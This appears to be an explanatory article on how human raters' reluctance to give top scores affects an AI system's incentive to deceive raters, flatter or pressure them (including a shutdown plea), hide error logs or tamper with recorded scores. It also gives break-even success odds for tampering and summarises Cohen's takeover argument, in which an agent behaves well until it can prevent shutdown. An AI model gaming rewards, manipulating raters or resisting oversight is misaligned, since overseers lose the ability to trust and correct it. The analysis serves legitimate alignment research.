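# How human raters' reluctance to give top scores affects an AI system's incentive to bypass them

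## Ratings, reward models and the unused top of the scale

Developers train many AI systems partly on human judgement. People score a system's answers, or pick the better of two, and training makes the kinds of answer they favour more common. Raters differ in how freely they give high scores, and some almost never give the highest one. If honest work cannot reach the top of the scale, a system could in principle get the remaining reward by misleading the rater, making the rater more generous, or altering the recorded score. No published experiment appears to have varied raters' willingness to give top scores and then measured manipulation, so most of the evidence is indirect.

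Suppose a rater marks a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 but never gives a 5, because she thinks no answer is perfect. She gives excellent answers a 4. The chatbot averages 3.5 with her, and its developer trains it to score higher. Better answers can raise the average only to 4. The scoring form still allows a 5, however, so any way of getting a 5 recorded would score a full point more than the best honest answer can.

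Training strengthens whatever scored well, so if a behaviour that gets the extra point turns up during training, it will tend to become more frequent. The chatbot has an incentive in this sense, whether or not it wants the point.

### How ratings become a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They have it write several answers to each of many prompts, and people rate or compare the answers. The developers then fit a reward model to those judgements. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Finally, the language model writes answers to more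 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Reward models save labour, because reinforcement learning needs far more scored examples than people can supply. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, makes this case for them. But a reward model learns the raters' scoring habits along with their opinions. If a developer fits one directly to the scores of the rater who never gives a 5, it will predict numbers between 1 and 4 for ordinary answers, because its training data contains no other scores.

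Developers usually repeat these steps. In production they keep updating the preference data and the reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The repetition matters here because raters then score the trained system's own answers, and those scores are used to train it again.

Reward models have errors, and a system trained hard enough towards high scores will find them. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the system moves away from the starting model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives the standard reason, which is that training without the penalty can exploit the reward model and carry the system too far from where it began. The training program divides an answer's current probability by its probability under the starting model, then subtracts the natural logarithm of that ratio multiplied by beta,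 a number that sets the penalty's strength. With beta at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 of a point, and one that has become a million times as likely loses about 1.4. So the penalty is largest for behaviour that the starting model almost never produced, which may include elaborate manipulation.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct, such as the result of a calculation. Other AI models also supply much of the feedback that people once gave. A checking program gives full marks to any answer that passes, so the problem of withheld top scores arises mainly where a person's opinion, or a model's imitation of it, sets the reward.

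### What counts as a top score

Lambert's sample scale runs from 1 to 5, with 5 for an answer that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful", while *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) used a scale of 1 to 10 in its experiments. A rater can easily withhold the top score by stopping at 4 on the first scale or 9 on the second.

A slider replaces the numbers with a continuous track, and its far end is the top score. Some sliders record how good one answer is, and others record how strongly the rater prefers one answer to another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the second design as a way to combine scores with comparisons. The far end of a preference slider means a large difference between two answers, both of which may be bad.

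On a thumbs up or down scale, a thumbs up is both the top score and the only favourable one. A rater who would have given an answer 4 out of 5 will probably give it a thumbs up, which is full marks. The reluctance to give top scores persists only if the rater reserves the thumbs up for outstanding work.

In a pairwise comparison, the top score is a win, and raters must give it to one of the answers unless the interface allows ties. Winning is weak evidence of absolute quality because, as Lambert points out, every answer on offer may be wrong. In some interfaces, raters also record how much better the winner is. Anthropic's early work used eight levels of preference, with no middle option, but trained only on which answer the rater preferred.

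A rater's habits do not necessarily carry over neatly from one format to another. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had annotators score pairs of answers side by side from 1 to 7, then compared the resulting ranking with the one implied by scores that annotators had given to single answers. The two rankings disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together.

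Comparisons do not come with numbers attached, so developers need a rule for turning them into scores. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 0.5. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 0.73, two points to 0.88, and four points to 0.98. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A harsh rater and a generous one who rank answers in the same order produce identical comparisons, and so identical reward models. The formula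 also has no highest score, and the probability approaches 1 as the lead grows but never reaches it.

Learning from comparisons does not fully remove the problem, because the comparisons are often built from ratings. Lambert describes datasets whose makers rated each answer separately, then paired the highest-rated one with a lower-rated one. If our rater gives a 4 to both a good answer and a superb one, those two are never paired. For Llama 2, Meta trained the reward model to separate two answers by a wider margin when raters reported a bigger difference between them. Raters who avoid the ends of such a scale report smaller differences, so the training does less to set excellent answers apart.

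### Headroom and its two parts

Headroom is the distance between the score that honest work receives, h, and the highest score that the scale allows, M. The rater in the example has a practical ceiling, c, which is the highest score she actually gives, even to work she thinks excellent. Her ceiling divides the headroom in two:

M − h = (c − h) + (M − c)

With h = 3.5, c = 4 and M = 5, the headroom is 1.5 points. Better answers can earn half a point of that (the earnable gap). The rater withholds the remaining point (the reserved gap) however good the work is.

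Suppose the rater starts giving 5s to excellent answers, while the chatbot's current answers still average 3.5. The headroom is still 1.5, but the chatbot can now earn all of it with better answers. A low average score therefore does not show that a rater is withholding top scores.

A lack of 5s in the data does not show a practical ceiling either, because none of the work may have deserved a 5. To establish a ceiling, someone has to know how good the work was, or at least how good the rater thought it was. In *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla (2026) make the related point that a narrow range of scores in staff appraisals is not in itself evidence that the scores are invalid, since much depends on what they are for.

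How a system could receive a reward of 5 depends on how ratings enter training. If the rater's form feeds straight into training, a 5 on the form gives a reward of 5. If training instead uses a reward model that was trained only on scores up to 4, that model has no examples of a 5. But the usual output layer has no upper limit, so the model might predict 4.6 or 7 for a sufficiently unusual answer. Raters' reluctance to go above 4 therefore limits scores on the form more reliably than it limits the reward model's predictions.

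### Four patterns that look alike

Researchers who study tests and surveys have separate names for the rating habits that can leave the top of a scale empty or crowded. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, define severity as a drop in the average score that the quality of the work does not explain; leniency is the opposite. They define centrality, or the central tendency effect, as an unexplained drop in the spread of scores, with too many of them in the middle. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, describe response styles as tendencies to answer in certain ways regardless of content. One of these is extreme response style; people high in it favour the end points of scales, while people low in it avoid them. A set of scores has a ceiling effect when so many items have the top score, for whatever reason, that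 the scale no longer separates good from excellent.

The invented scores below show how five answers of rising quality might fare under each pattern.

| Pattern | Poor | Weak | Fair | Good | Excellent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Severity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Central tendency | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Extreme response style (high) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
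| Ceiling effect | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |

The severe rater and the central rater both stop at 4, for different reasons. Severity lowers the excellent answer's score by a point and leaves the poor answer's unchanged. Central tendency also lowers the excellent answer's score by a point, but it raises the poor answer's by a point, which shrinks the gap between them from four points to two. A person who avoids end points out of habit could produce the same scores as the central rater. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the person also avoids end points on unrelated questions. The ceiling effect leaves scores hardly any room to rise, so improvement brings hardly any reward.

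Jin and Eckes work with a statistical model that makes the difference between severity and centrality exact. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 5, it sets

log-odds of a 5 over a 4 = quality − difficulty − severity − (centrality × threshold for a 5)

Suppose quality minus difficulty is 2 and the threshold is 1.5. A neutral rater, with severity 0 and centrality 1, then has log-odds of 0.5 of giving a 5 rather than a 4, so a 5 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 4. If severity rises to 2, a 5 is only 0.22 times as likely as a 4. If centrality rises to 2 instead, a 5 is 0.37 times as likely. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a model of the same family to the people who label data for AI evaluation. Its example is hate speech, where a severe rater needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful.

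The equation puts no limit on quality, so sufficiently good work would eventually draw a 5 from even the harshest rater. Under this model, a rater's practical ceiling is just a threshold that no answer has yet reached, and a more capable system may be able to earn the scores that seem out of reach today. The model does not fit a rater who refuses on principle to give a 5, however good the work is. Scores alone may not show which kind of rater a developer has.

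### Three ways of bypassing a rater

A system bypasses the rater when it raises its score by deceiving her, influencing her or tampering with the score rather than by doing better work. Some of these methods can raise the score further than others.

Deceiving the rater means making work look better than it is while she scores as usual. An answer with an invented citation might get a 4 where a plainly labelled guess would have got a 2. Deception alone cannot raise the score above 4, because she gives no 5s even to work she believes is flawless.

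Influencing the rater means changing how willing she is to give high scores. A chatbot might do this through flattery or pressure, such as a plea that the developer will shut it down if it gets anything below a 5. If the plea works, her practical ceiling rises and the chatbot can get scores in the reserved gap.

A system with access to the database could tamper with the ratings by writing a 5 beside its own answer. It would then receive M no matter how bad the answer was or how strict the rater was.

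A reserved gap therefore increases what a system can gain over honest work through influence or tampering, but not through deception. More generous scoring also has a downside. If the rater started giving 5s to work she thought excellent, a system that really produced excellent work could gain nothing more by tampering, but a convincing fake would also earn a 5 instead of a 4. The gap's value to an optimizer also depends on the KL penalty and the chance of failure.

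Leike and colleagues divide these problems slightly differently, into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, an agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to undesired behaviour. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model uses, its code, or the machine register that holds the result. Their example of gaming is an Atari experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. Over time, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its true game score collapsed. Their example of tampering is *Super Mario World*, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, write in a higher score. In 2018 they considered such cases somewhat contrived.

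Deceiving the rater is close to reward gaming, and writing a 5 into the database is clearly reward tampering. Influencing the rater falls between the two. A flattered rater still reads the answer and chooses the number herself, but the flattery has interfered with the feedback that trains the reward model, which Leike and colleagues count as tampering. The classification matters because they propose a more accurate reward model against gaming, and better protection of the software, hardware and feedback against tampering. Greater accuracy would not prevent influence, because a reward model that perfectly predicted a flattered rater's 5s would reward the flattery every time.

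## What a gap below the top score is worth to an optimizer

Suppose a system faces a single task. It can do honest work, which scores h, or try to bypass the rater. With probability p the attempt succeeds and the system receives the scale maximum, M. Otherwise the developer catches it and records a low score, k. The attempt then averages

pM + (1 − p)k

which is more than h whenever

p > (h − k) / (M − k)

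This break-even formula and the comparison of deception, influence and tampering that follows from it are original calculations using ordinary expected values, not published results about raters.

On a scale from 1 to 5 with k = 1, a system whose honest work scores 3 gains from bypassing if more than half its attempts succeed. The threshold rises to 0.75 at an honest score of 4 and to 0.95 at 4.8. The failure rate at which the system breaks even is (M − h)/(M − k), or the headroom divided by everything at stake. It falls from one in four at a score of 4 to one in twenty at 4.8.

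Harsher punishment also raises the threshold, but it takes a lot of punishment to match a modest rise in honest scores. With honest work at 4, the developer would have to score a caught attempt at −15 to get the same threshold of 0.95. Some failed attempts may also go unnoticed. A system could hand in good work, try to edit the ratings database, fail, and still receive nearly its honest score. If failure lowers its score by only 0.2 points, trying to bypass the raters raises its expected score whenever the chance of success is above one in six.

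Behaviour above the threshold tends to spread during training and behaviour below it to die out, even though no part of a training program performs this calculation. The formula treats the decision in isolation, whereas a system that plans over many tasks also risks losing future scores.

### How far each kind of bypassing can raise a score

The formula assumes that a successful attempt earns M, which is true of tampering. A deceived rater still gives no more than her practical ceiling, c, so c replaces M for deception. The table compares a reluctant rater, who never gives more than 4, with a willing one, who gives excellent work a 5. A caught attempt scores 1 in every case.

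| Honest work | Ceiling (c) | Honest score (h) | Most that deception gains | Deception pays above | Most that tampering gains | Tampering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 4 | 3 | 1 point | p = 0.67 | 2 points | p = 0.50 |
| Mediocre | 5 | 3 | 2 points | p = 0.50 | 2 points | p = 0.50 |
| Excellent | 4 | 4 | nothing | never | 1 point | p = 0.75 |
| Excellent | 5 | 5 | nothing | never | nothing | never |

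Reluctance alone therefore favours tampering over deception, whether the work is mediocre or excellent. But tampering may still be the worse bet, because it can be much less likely to succeed. With a reluctant rater and mediocre work, a deception that succeeds nine times in ten averages 3.7, while tampering that succeeds six times in ten averages 3.4.

Influence lies between the two, depending on how much it changes the rater's scoring. If flattery persuades the reluctant rater to give excellent work a 5 half the time, a successful attempt earns an average score of 4.5 and flattery is worthwhile when p is above 0.86. If it persuades her every time, the threshold falls to 0.75, the same as for tampering.

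A low score matters only relative to the other scores the system could get. Suppose a rater gives honest work a 4, a convincing fake a 5 and a caught fake a 2. Faking then has the higher expected score if the chance of escaping detection is above 0.67. If she becomes harsher and takes a point off all three, that threshold stays the same. The same result holds in training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, includes a proof that adding the same amount to every answer's reward for a prompt leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

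This cancellation can fail in two ways. First, if a caught fake already scored 1, the harsher rater cannot lower it, so her harshness reduces the reward for honest work but not the reward for getting caught. If honest work falls from 4 to 3 and a convincing fake from 5 to 4, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.67. Second, if the system tampers with the database and writes in a 5 itself, the rater's harshness does not lower that score.

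### From gaps to odds under a KL penalty

The break-even formula shows whether bypassing pays, but not how often a trained system would do it. For training with a KL penalty there is a standard answer. The penalty on an answer is beta times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since the start. At the optimum, every answer has the same reward left after the penalty, because otherwise training could raise the average by moving probability towards the answer with more left over. So if bypassing earns a higher reward than honest work, its penalty must be higher by exactly that gap. This gives

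final odds of bypassing = starting odds × e^(gap / beta)

*Direct Preference Optimization* bases its training method on this exponential form. The form is much older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces related forms through statistical physics and control theory.

Suppose a developer rescales the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. An honest score of 4 becomes 0.75, leaving a gap of 0.25 below the top score. Suppose also that beta is 0.05 and the starting model bypasses the rater once for every 1,000 honest answers. The results below assume that every bypass attempt succeeds.

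| Honest score | Gap after rescaling | Odds multiply by | Final odds of bypassing | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 22,026 | 22 to 1 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 148 | 1 to 6.7 | 13% |
| 4.8 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 1 to 368 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

Raising honest scores from 4 to 4.8 cuts the gap to a fifth and the multiplier to about a fiftieth. This is the strongest argument in the theory for giving excellent work top marks. Still, the last row does not reach zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the starting model, whatever the value of beta. Top scores for honest work remove the pressure towards bypassing, but they do not train out any bypassing the model already does.

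The risk of failure shrinks the gap. A bypass attempt that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise scores 0 has an average reward of 0.9. Against honest work at 0.75, the gap is 0.15, and the odds of attempting a bypass grow 20-fold, rather than the 148-fold they would if success were certain. Against honest work at 0.95, the gap is negative and the odds shrink to about a third. The odds stay the same at the break-even probability, where the attempt's average reward equals the score for honest work.

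The table also assumes that all honest answers score the same. Suppose instead that half score 3 and half score 4. Using their average of 3.5 gives final odds of 1.8 to 1 in favour of bypassing. But training also moves probability from the honest 3s to the honest 4s, and including this lowers the odds to about 0.3 to 1. So the most important gap is the one above the best honest answers that the starting model already gives fairly often. If those answers are already at the rater's ceiling, only the reserved gap remains.

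All these figures depend on the gap relative to beta. Doubling beta to 0.1 cuts the 148-fold increase to 12-fold. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a beta of 0.05 for the main runs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), but their rewards were the raw output of a reward model trained on comparisons, not ratings between 0 and 1. On that scale, a lead of one unit means that a rater would prefer the answer 73% of the time. At the optimum, such a lead would multiply an answer's odds by e^20, or about 485 million. A finite training run may stop far short of that optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the pressure than to how often a real system will cheat.

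*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as beta shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. Some developers remove the penalty by setting beta to 0. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is common when training models to reason because a program that checks answers against fixed rules does not have the reward-model errors that the penalty guards against. The penalty is still widely used, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025).

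With no penalty, the size of the gap affects how fast training shifts towards bypassing, but not the final result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove. Under its idealised learning dynamics, the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes linearly over training time. In the simplest case, where it grows at a rate equal to the gap, bypassing would go from 1 in 1,000 to even odds in 28 units of training time with a gap of 0.25, and in 138 units with a gap of 0.05. A smaller gap would therefore give the developer more time to notice.

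### Training that compares answers within a group

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, can make even this difference in speed disappear. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current reasoning training. The training program samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores them all. It then gives each answer an advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that answer more likely (or less likely, if the advantage is negative):

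advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If seven honest answers in a group of eight score 4 and one tampered answer scores 5, the mean is 4.125 and the tampered answer is 0.875 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 gives an advantage of about 2.65. If the honest answers score 4.9 instead, the tampered answer is only 0.0875 above the mean, but the standard deviation also shrinks tenfold, to 0.033, so the advantage is still 2.65. Whenever seven of the eight answers tie and the other scores higher, its advantage is the square root of 7, however small its lead, even if the lead comes only from an error in the reward model.

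*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the division puts prompts with different ranges of reward on the same scale. For a group of two, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that the division preserves only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the higher-scoring response gets the same advantage however small the difference.

This also changes the break-even point (another original calculation). If the seven honest answers tie and the eighth is an attempt to bypass the raters, the attempt receives +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it is caught, so training favours it whenever it succeeds more than half the time. That threshold is the same whether honest work scores 3, 4 or 4.9, although the ordinary formula would put it at 0.975 for a score of 4.9. The exception is when honest work scores exactly 5, because success then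 brings nothing and getting caught still brings −2.65.

Honest answers in a real group rarely all get the same score, and the incentive to tamper depends on how their scores are spread as well as on their average. Suppose six honest answers score 5 and one scores 4. A tampered answer that scores 5 then gets an advantage of only 0.38, the same as each honest 5, and tampering must succeed about 87% of the time to be worthwhile. A rater who gives most good answers a 5 protects against tampering much better here than a reward model that gives every good answer a 4.9, although the averages are nearly the same.

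If all eight answers score 5, or all eight score 4, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal to prefer a superb answer to a good one. Such ties are common. Bay and Yearick estimated that they occur in 44% of groups of eight, based on the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that a program marks right or wrong. Unlike a tie at 5, a tie at 4 leaves room for a higher score. If a reluctant rater gives both good and superb answers a 4, better work cannot earn that higher score, but tampering can.

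One remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues do in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses the score minus the group mean. The lone 5 then has an advantage of 0.875 when the other scores are 4s and 0.0875 when they are 4.9s, so the size of the gap matters again. The break-even points also return to 0.75 and 0.975. Liu and colleagues had a different reason for the change, which was that the division gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a group split 7–1 has a small spread, so the division inflates its advantages. A system that has only just stumbled on a way to bypass its rater will tend to produce such groups.

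Dropping the division has a drawback, because the division also amplifies rare answers that really are better. Lambert notes that without it, training gives less weight to questions the model almost always gets wrong, where the occasional correct answer could be especially valuable. This drawback may be small in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average improvement of 0.06 on its measure of honest expression of uncertainty after dropping the division in a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. However, that test was not designed to measure tampering.

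Dropping the division also makes the advantages smaller overall. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the reduction at nearly threefold for right-or-wrong rewards in groups of eight. A developer could offset that by taking larger training steps, but this would not remove the tenfold difference between a gap of 1 and a gap of 0.1.

### Raters who see only part of the work

So far the chance of deceiving a rater has been an arbitrary number. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) derives when deception benefits the system, based on what the rater can see and what she believes about the rest. In the paper's model, the rater compares records of a system's work, each showing only part of what happened. She values a record at the average worth of the histories that could lie behind it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The Bradley–Terry formula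 converts these values into the probability that she chooses one record over another. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the system to produce work that looks valuable to her.

The paper defines two errors for any history of events:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation error = max(0, true value − apparent value)

It then compares the system that RLHF produces with one that does what is best. Deceptive inflation means that the RLHF system has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value. Overjustification means that it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true value, because informing the rater about its good work loses more value for her than it adds.

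Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, used chores to explain the difference in Filan's interview, *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch is engaging in deceptive inflation, because the house looks cleaner than it is. A child who keeps carrying a broom through the living room so that parents watching television see the cleaning in progress is overjustifying. Neither definition requires intent to deceive, because trial and error can produce both behaviours.

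Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, ordinary RLHF must produce at least one of these failures whenever the system it prefers is not truly best and the truly best system is not best by RLHF's measure. Apparent value minus true value equals overestimation error minus underestimation error. Moving from the truly best system to the one RLHF prefers raises apparent value and lowers true value, so overestimation error must rise or underestimation error must fall.

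Their main example is a system that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. In the example's scoring, skipping CUDA is worth 0 and a visible failure to install it costs 5 points. The system can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure costs 5 + r, where r is the rater's extra dislike of concealment. When the log shows the drivers but nothing about CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the system skipped CUDA or hid a failure. If she puts the probability of a hidden failure at s, she takes off s × (5 + r) points. Hiding a failure beats showing it whenever that is less than 5, so the system learns to hide errors if

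s < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the rater must be more than 83% sure that a blank log conceals a failure before the system does better by being honest. With r = 5, the threshold is 50%. If she has no particular dislike of concealment, the system does better by hiding errors unless she is certain. In simulations with an artificial rater, the system switched from hiding errors to logging them honestly exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

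A rater's suspicion can also make the system behave worse. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing properly, so the system should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that blank logs hide failures takes off 5.4 points when the system stops, a larger penalty than for a visible failure. RLHF therefore trains the system to attempt the installation anyway, with full logging, just to show that it is hiding nothing. Too much trust causes the opposite problem. In a second example, the rater is 90% confident that a quiet log means another package, NumPy, was installed successfully. The system learns not to install it and receives an apparent value of 4.5 for doing nothing.

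Deceptive inflation can narrow only the earnable gap, which lies below the rater's own ceiling. Suppose a reluctant rater would give a flawless installation a 4 and a hidden failure a 1. If the log leaves her 80% confident that the installation succeeded, the weighted average of those scores is 3.4. Better concealment can raise that average towards 4 but not past it, because an average can't exceed the highest score in it. Overjustification also works below her ceiling, by getting her to recognise good work that she would otherwise have missed.

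Lang and colleagues' model doesn't include the gap that raters leave below the top score, because its rater makes comparisons, which have no top score to withhold. Lang and colleagues also assume that the rater's values stay fixed, which rules out influence, and that training uses the choices she actually makes, which rules out tampering.

The result distinguishes two kinds of harshness that would both show up as low scores. If the rater takes a point off everything, the system's incentive to hide errors doesn't change. If she becomes more suspicious of blank logs, hiding errors can stop benefiting the system, even if she never gives a 5.

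## Whether top scores would remove a planning agent's motive

For an agent that plans ahead, the gain from tampering and the punishment for it can both last. Suppose the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and honest work earns it 0.95. Its discount factor is 0.99, so it values each reward at 99% of what the same reward would be worth one step sooner. A steady reward of r is then worth r / (1 − 0.99), or 100r, in total, so honest work is worth 95 and a permanent reward of 1 is worth 100.

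Now suppose the agent finds a way to tamper, and success would bring it a 1 at every step from then on, a gain of 5 over honest work. If the agent loses only the current step's reward of 0.95 when it fails, and then goes back to honest work, tampering has a higher expected reward than honest work whenever its chance of success, p, is above about 0.16. If the developer responds to a failed attempt by switching the agent off for good, the agent loses all 95, and p must be above 0.95. The single-task break-even formula gives the same threshold for these scores.

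The table shows the value of p above which tampering pays, for this agent and for others with different honest rewards.

| Honest reward | Failure costs one step | Failure costs ten steps | Failure costs all future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | never | never | never |

A small gap therefore matters most when punishment is brief, and more to an agent that looks further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent gain of 0.05 per step is worth only 0.5 in total, and the threshold for a one-step punishment rises from 0.16 to 0.66.

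The table assumes that honest work will keep earning rewards, which an agent may have reason to doubt. Giving honest work the top score may therefore not remove the agent's motive to bypass its raters, although the last row suggests it would.

### The case that a capable planner would tamper

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its own reward, even if people could measure perfectly how well it was doing. Cohen explained the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

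Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward might be the number on the box, or it might be the number that reaches the camera. An agent that believed the first would try to improve the world. An agent that believed the second would try to control what the camera sees. Cohen needs six assumptions to get from there to his conclusion:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. An agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, for example, has to work out early in each game what earns points.
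2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will run a test if the answer is worth more than the test costs. Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce such agents, though he has designed one that is an exception.
3. It does not start out heavily biased towards the box explanation. A chess program probably would be, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory involving planet Earth and a computer that someone could interfere with.
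4. Testing is cheap. The agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which rules out the box explanation.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it secure control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent at any game that is possible to win. The opponent here is humanity, which would want to stop it.

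An agent that only changed a line of its own code would expect people to notice and shut it down, so Cohen thinks it would also have to secure its position against them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy that leaves people with none to grow food.

The interviewers asked whether developers could teach the agent that the paper doesn't count, say by pressing a button whenever a reward is false. Cohen replied that a slightly longer version of the camera explanation would still fit, namely that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He left open whether enough such tricks could make that explanation too complicated for the agent to take seriously.

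Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, restate the argument as it applies to AI systems trained on human feedback. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a grown grizzly can take the fish out of the trainer's hand. An AI system's reward is a number in computer memory, and a system that understands this could write in the maximum at every step, even when it finds no way to do what people ask. It would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to prevent a shutdown. Bengio and colleagues call tampering with the reward the "uniquely correct" lesson for a reward-maximiser to draw from its training, because the number in memory was what all its past successes had in common.

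### When honest work already earns the maximum

Cohen's argument applies even when the box shows 1, because an agent that receives the maximum reward today can still make tomorrow's maximum more certain. In the interview, he says an agent would act to raise its probability of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, for instance by building defences against comets.

The same is true with less extreme numbers. Suppose honest work earns 1 at every step, but after each step there is a 0.1% chance that the rewards stop permanently, because the developer retires the system or the raters change their standards. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest work is then worth about 91. A guaranteed 0.95 at every step would be worth 95, so the agent has more to gain from making its reward permanent than it did when raters withheld top scores. Even if a failed attempt would leave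 it with no further reward, tampering has a higher expected value than honest work when its probability of success is above about 0.91.

One reply is that trying to make a reward more secure is itself risky. With Cohen's figures, an attempt that forfeits everything if it fails is worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below about nine in ten million. Cohen similarly says that once an agent's reward is nearly assured, an untried action such as taking its own computer apart looks not worth the risk. He answers the more general worry about risk with the fifth and sixth assumptions, which give the agent a workable plan and opponents it can reliably beat. The certainty argument is therefore much stronger for a system whose abilities far exceed people's than for one that might easily get caught.

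Another way to avoid the problem, which Cohen himself proposes, is to give the agent a short horizon. An agent that cares only about the next hour's rewards has no use for a comet defence. He suggests sealing the agent in a room with a human operator who gives the rewards, and ending the period it cares about before the door opens. The agent could still manipulate the operator for a higher score, but it would gain nothing from what the operator did after the door opened. Developers would have to be sure that the agent couldn't interfere with the clock that ends the period.

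Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has no reason to alter its reward function if the function already gives maximal reward in every state. This is a much stronger condition than top marks for honest work, because the agent must also get maximal reward when its work is bad or it has done none. The reward then could not guide the agent's behavior, so a developer can't meet this condition and still use ratings to improve a system.

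### Changing what the agent maximises

Everitt and colleagues would rather change how the agent evaluates its plans. By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase the reward it observes. To look for such goals, they draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. If no path of arrows runs from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward it is maximising, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with that function. A path shows only that such a goal is possible.

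The paper's running example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond by mistake. If the agent visits the user, the error is corrected. Other squares let the agent change these rewards itself. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both to 1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

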